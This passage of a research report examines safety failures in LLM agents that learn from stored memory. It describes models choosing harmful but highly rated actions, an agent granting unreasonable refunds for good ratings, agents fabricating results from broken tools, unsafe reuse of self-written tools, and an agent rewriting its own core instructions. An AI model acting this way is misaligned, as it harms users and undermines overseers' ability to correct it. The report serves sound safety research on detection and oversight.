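| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Total of 40 |
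|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |

On average, top models chose the highly rated but harmful action in more than 60% of cases. GPT-5 did so in 35% of cases in this run, although the paper names it among the models above 60%. The researchers suspect that models resist the memory more when the stakes are high. Claude Sonnet 4 told the gunshot victim to call the emergency services, and explained that a real emergency mattered more than the poor ratings this advice had received.

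These cases show how easily a misleading memory sways a model, but not how often an agent would build up such a memory. The researchers wrote the past interactions by hand, and the service agent's instructions defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90.

They also let a memory develop over 100 rounds of simulated customer service, testing the agent on ten requests every ten rounds. Its safety stayed about the same until round 60, when it collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating and begun to associate refunds with high ratings.

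This is a single run, and the simulated customers may have encouraged the failure. The rating prompt in the appendix is for a sales scenario and tells the customer to give high marks only to a salesperson who lies about a drone. It isn't clear what prompt the service run used.

In a smaller experiment, agents attempted 30 tasks with tools the researchers had deliberately broken. A memory of about 1,300 past plans raised the share of made-up results from 63.3% to 73.3% for Qwen3-Coder-480B and from 60% to 70% for GPT-4.1. Each increase is only three cases, so this is weak evidence.

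### Insecure tools, and secure tools used badly

Shao and colleagues made 25 pairs of tasks to test self-written tools. In the first task of one pair, the user wants to unpack an archive into a folder, and the agent writes and saves a tool for this. In the second, the user has another archive, but one of its file paths points outside the folder, to a system file. The saved tool does not check file paths, so it could overwrite that file.

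Across eight models, the agent did something unsafe in the second task 65.5% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. The figure of "over 76%" for leading models in the paper's introduction is roughly the worst model's rate.

The saved tool was insecure in 34.5% of cases. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. A person who reviewed only the stored code would therefore miss almost half these failures. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removes names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records. The output still contained ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

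The study doesn't show how much of this risk comes from reuse, because the researchers didn't test whether an agent that wrote new code for the second task would make the same mistakes.

### Warnings, and results with newer models

Shao and colleagues told the agent that its memories were only for reference and that it had to decide for itself. SE-Agent's refusals of malicious requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, which restored a little over a quarter of the loss. Successful attacks fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. In the cases about ratings, the average share of unsafe responses fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The warning didn't reduce the share of bugs the agent fixed, so it is worth adding, but most of the problem remains.

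One paper suggests scanning the code of self-written tools for known weaknesses before storing it, and having a model check it again before each new use. The second check matters because many of the failures involved tools that were themselves sound. The paper does not test either check.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on ratings and tools with 11 newer models. The table gives the average share of unsafe responses, again with ten cases per subject for each model.

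| Subject | No memory | Misleading memory | Misleading memory and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48.2% | 80.9% | 53.6% |
| Service | 0.9% | 89.1% | 80.0% |
| Medicine | 0% | 63.6% | 55.5% |
| Finance | 0.9% | 31.8% | 23.6% |

Newer models were therefore not generally immune. In sales, though, about half of the responses were unsafe even without memory, so memory explains less of the problem there. The warning lowered GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales from 100% to 0% but left them at 100% in service. For two other models, it raised the rate of unsafe responses in sales by 20 points, though that is only two cases.

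Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any subject, with or without the memory, so susceptibility to misleading ratings is not inevitable. But the same model reused a saved tool unsafely in 40% of cases, so passing one of these tests is little evidence that a model will pass the other. Across all 11 models, the rate of unsafe tool reuse ranged from 24% to 56%. Liu and colleagues' comparison with a rate of zero before the agents began saving tools isn't informative, because an agent with no saved tools can't reuse one. A reminder to treat saved tools as potentially unsafe lowered the average rate from 43.2% to 35.2% in the ten models tested with it.

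This isn't an independent replication, because both papers come largely from Shanghai AI Laboratory and share several researchers. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a different benchmark, adds some support. Attacks succeeded much less often after the researchers removed a memory they had built to resemble one shaped by earlier learning. Models were also susceptible to biased user feedback, and results were similar with A-MEM, a more realistic memory system. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) still describes the safety of agents that learn while in use as largely unexplored.

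### The case for readable memory

Learning from stored reflections arguably makes oversight easier because the reflections are text that people can search and compare with earlier versions, unlike changes to a model's weights. Shinn and colleagues suggested in the Reflexion paper that people could monitor an agent's reflections to check its intentions before it uses a tool.

The learning is also easy to undo. Because the weights are frozen, emptying the memory restores the agent the developer tested, as long as the agent has changed nothing else, such as its instructions or tools. Overseers can run the same request with and without a particular lesson and compare the results.

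In the refund experiment, Shao and colleagues used readable logs to trace a sudden failure to one refund and the rating that followed. This is good evidence that readable records can help people diagnose a failure after it has happened. Preventing one is harder, because a reviewer would have to recognise the problem in advance.

### What a reviewer can miss

The amount of text makes oversight difficult. In Song and colleagues' long run, ReasoningBank's store reached 665 entries. At one minute per entry, reading them all would take about 11 hours, and the agent would keep adding more. A reviewer who has to approve dozens of entries a day will probably start approving them without reading them closely.

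Even a careful reader may find nothing wrong in the records. The refund record is accurate, because the agent did give a refund and the customer was pleased. The harm comes from the pattern across several records and what the agent infers from it. SE-Agent's strategies were about fixing bugs, so a reviewer would probably have had no reason to connect them with malware.

The text of a lesson is also a poor guide to what the agent will do. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, agents often ignored the content of distilled lessons. A worrying lesson or a sensible safety rule in memory may therefore have no effect, and someone has to watch what the agent does to find out.

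Deleting a bad lesson leaves behind any later lessons the agent derived from it. Emptying the whole memory removes those too, but it also removes everything useful. For SE-Agent, that would presumably lower the share of bugs it fixes from 60% back to 46%. Emptying the memory also can't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as issuing a refund or sending an email.

### Memory in deployed agents

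Several products, including the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, already write their own memory, and they differ in how much control they give the user. Codex users have to turn the feature on, which is a form of approval, but not approval of each lesson the agent stores.

Dash and colleagues describe HERMES as saving memories freely, which leaves more to the model. HERMES loads its memory into every new session, so a change to that memory can affect the next session even if the user never asks the agent to look anything up.

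OpenClaw, a free open-source agent, can rewrite its own core instructions, which are in a file called SOUL. It runs on the user's computer, where it can execute commands, edit files and control a browser, and people talk to it through apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. Liu and colleagues found that OpenClaw kept what it had learned in six places: the context window, new text files, logs, changes to its Python code, its skill files and SOUL. The user can in principle open the files, but someone who checks only the memory notes would miss a change to the code or the core instructions.

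In one experiment, OpenClaw agents used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for 48 hours. Some models read posts without changing their files, while others, especially MiniMax-M2.1, often rewrote their SOUL file. Agents whose original SOUL file put security first and required verification mostly did not change it. This suggests that starting instructions can limit how much an agent changes itself, although the agent could still change those instructions.

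The rewritten instructions didn't make the agents less safe. Liu and colleagues took the SOUL file that one MiniMax-M2.1 agent had rewritten and tested it with four models on 30 prompt injections:

| Model | Successful attacks, original file | Successful attacks, rewritten file |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
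| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

This is evidence that an agent does not always become less safe when it rewrites itself. The agent probably changed as it did because of what it had been reading, since 34 of Moltbook's 100 most popular posts were about safety awareness. An agent that read a forum about other topics might have changed differently. The test also covers only one rewritten file and one kind of attack, and it leaves out the five other places where OpenClaw stores what it learns.

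### Approval, records and expiry

Requiring a person to approve each lesson before the agent stores it is the most direct safeguard, but there is little evidence on how well it works. The closest evidence comes from Xiong and colleagues, who used a strict check in place of a human reviewer and tripled one agent's success rate compared with storing everything. But the check used the correct answers, which a real reviewer often wouldn't have, and the researchers measured success rather than safety.

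Asking for approval only where a mistake would do serious harm may be more practical. Shao and colleagues recommend human approval for high-stakes actions and human review whenever an agent tries to change its basic goals or safety constraints. Approving actions rather than lessons helps even when no one has found the faulty lesson. If a person has to confirm every large refund, an agent that has learned to give refunds too freely can do less damage.

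Records of where a lesson came from can help guard against tampering by outsiders, but they help less with misevolution, where the source is the agent's own experience and the record is accurate. A more useful record would show which ratings a lesson is based on, so that a reviewer could notice when a rule about refunds depends on a single happy customer. It would also show which older lessons the agent was using when it wrote the lesson, so that a reviewer who found a bad lesson could find the later ones that descend from it.

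A version history lets someone restore an earlier memory, and Shao and colleagues suggest combining it with a log that nobody can alter and labels for versions known to be safe. Jiang and colleagues' description of how to manage skills also includes versioning, monitoring for changes in performance, and retirement. These are sensible proposals borrowed from ordinary software, but neither paper tests whether they keep an agent safe. A history is only useful if someone knows which version to restore. In the refund experiment, someone could have used the tests run every ten rounds to choose the memory from round 50. Without those tests, they would have had 100 versions and no obvious place to start.

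Expiry dates and deletion keep a store small but can remove the wrong entries. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a memory that keeps whatever improves task performance will gradually lose its safety-critical entries. Suppose an agent has learned to ask before deleting a user's files. Asking takes time and sometimes leaves a task unfinished, so a rule that deletes lessons with a poor success rate may delete this one. The memory would then contain no record of the constraint. The argument is plausible, but the paper presents it as an observation about how such systems work, not as a measured rate. One precaution would be to keep safety rules in a separate file that the agent can read but not edit.

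### Repeating safety tests with the memory in place

Repeating the safety tests on the agent with its accumulated memory is the measure with the best evidence. Shao and colleagues found the drop in refusals this way, and a test of the model alone would have missed it. Such tests can detect a problem, but no one in these studies used them to decide when to restore an older memory and then measured whether users were safer.

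The faster an agent's safety can change, the more often it needs testing. The refund agent went from stable to unsafe within ten rounds, so a monthly test could come far too late. If the software tests the agent every 500 tasks and a bad lesson is equally likely to appear at any point between tests, the agent will complete about 250 tasks on average after the lesson appears and before the next test.

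Small tests also miss small changes. If a new memory makes the agent respond unsafely to 5% of requests, a test with ten requests will miss the problem about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A test with 160 requests, as in the malware experiment, would almost certainly find at least one unsafe response, but running it after every ten tasks would require 16 test requests per task. A schedule with less testing could use a few requests after every session and the full set whenever the agent changes a skill or its core instructions.

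The software also has to discard anything the agent writes to its memory during a test. Otherwise, the next result may only show that the agent remembers the questions.

A developer can't run these tests once for everyone, because two people with the same product soon have agents with different memories. The tests would have to run on each user's copy, probably automatically, with someone responsible for acting on a failure. They also need to cover several kinds of behaviour. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have passed a test on misleading ratings with a perfect score but used an unsafe tool in 10 of 25 cases.
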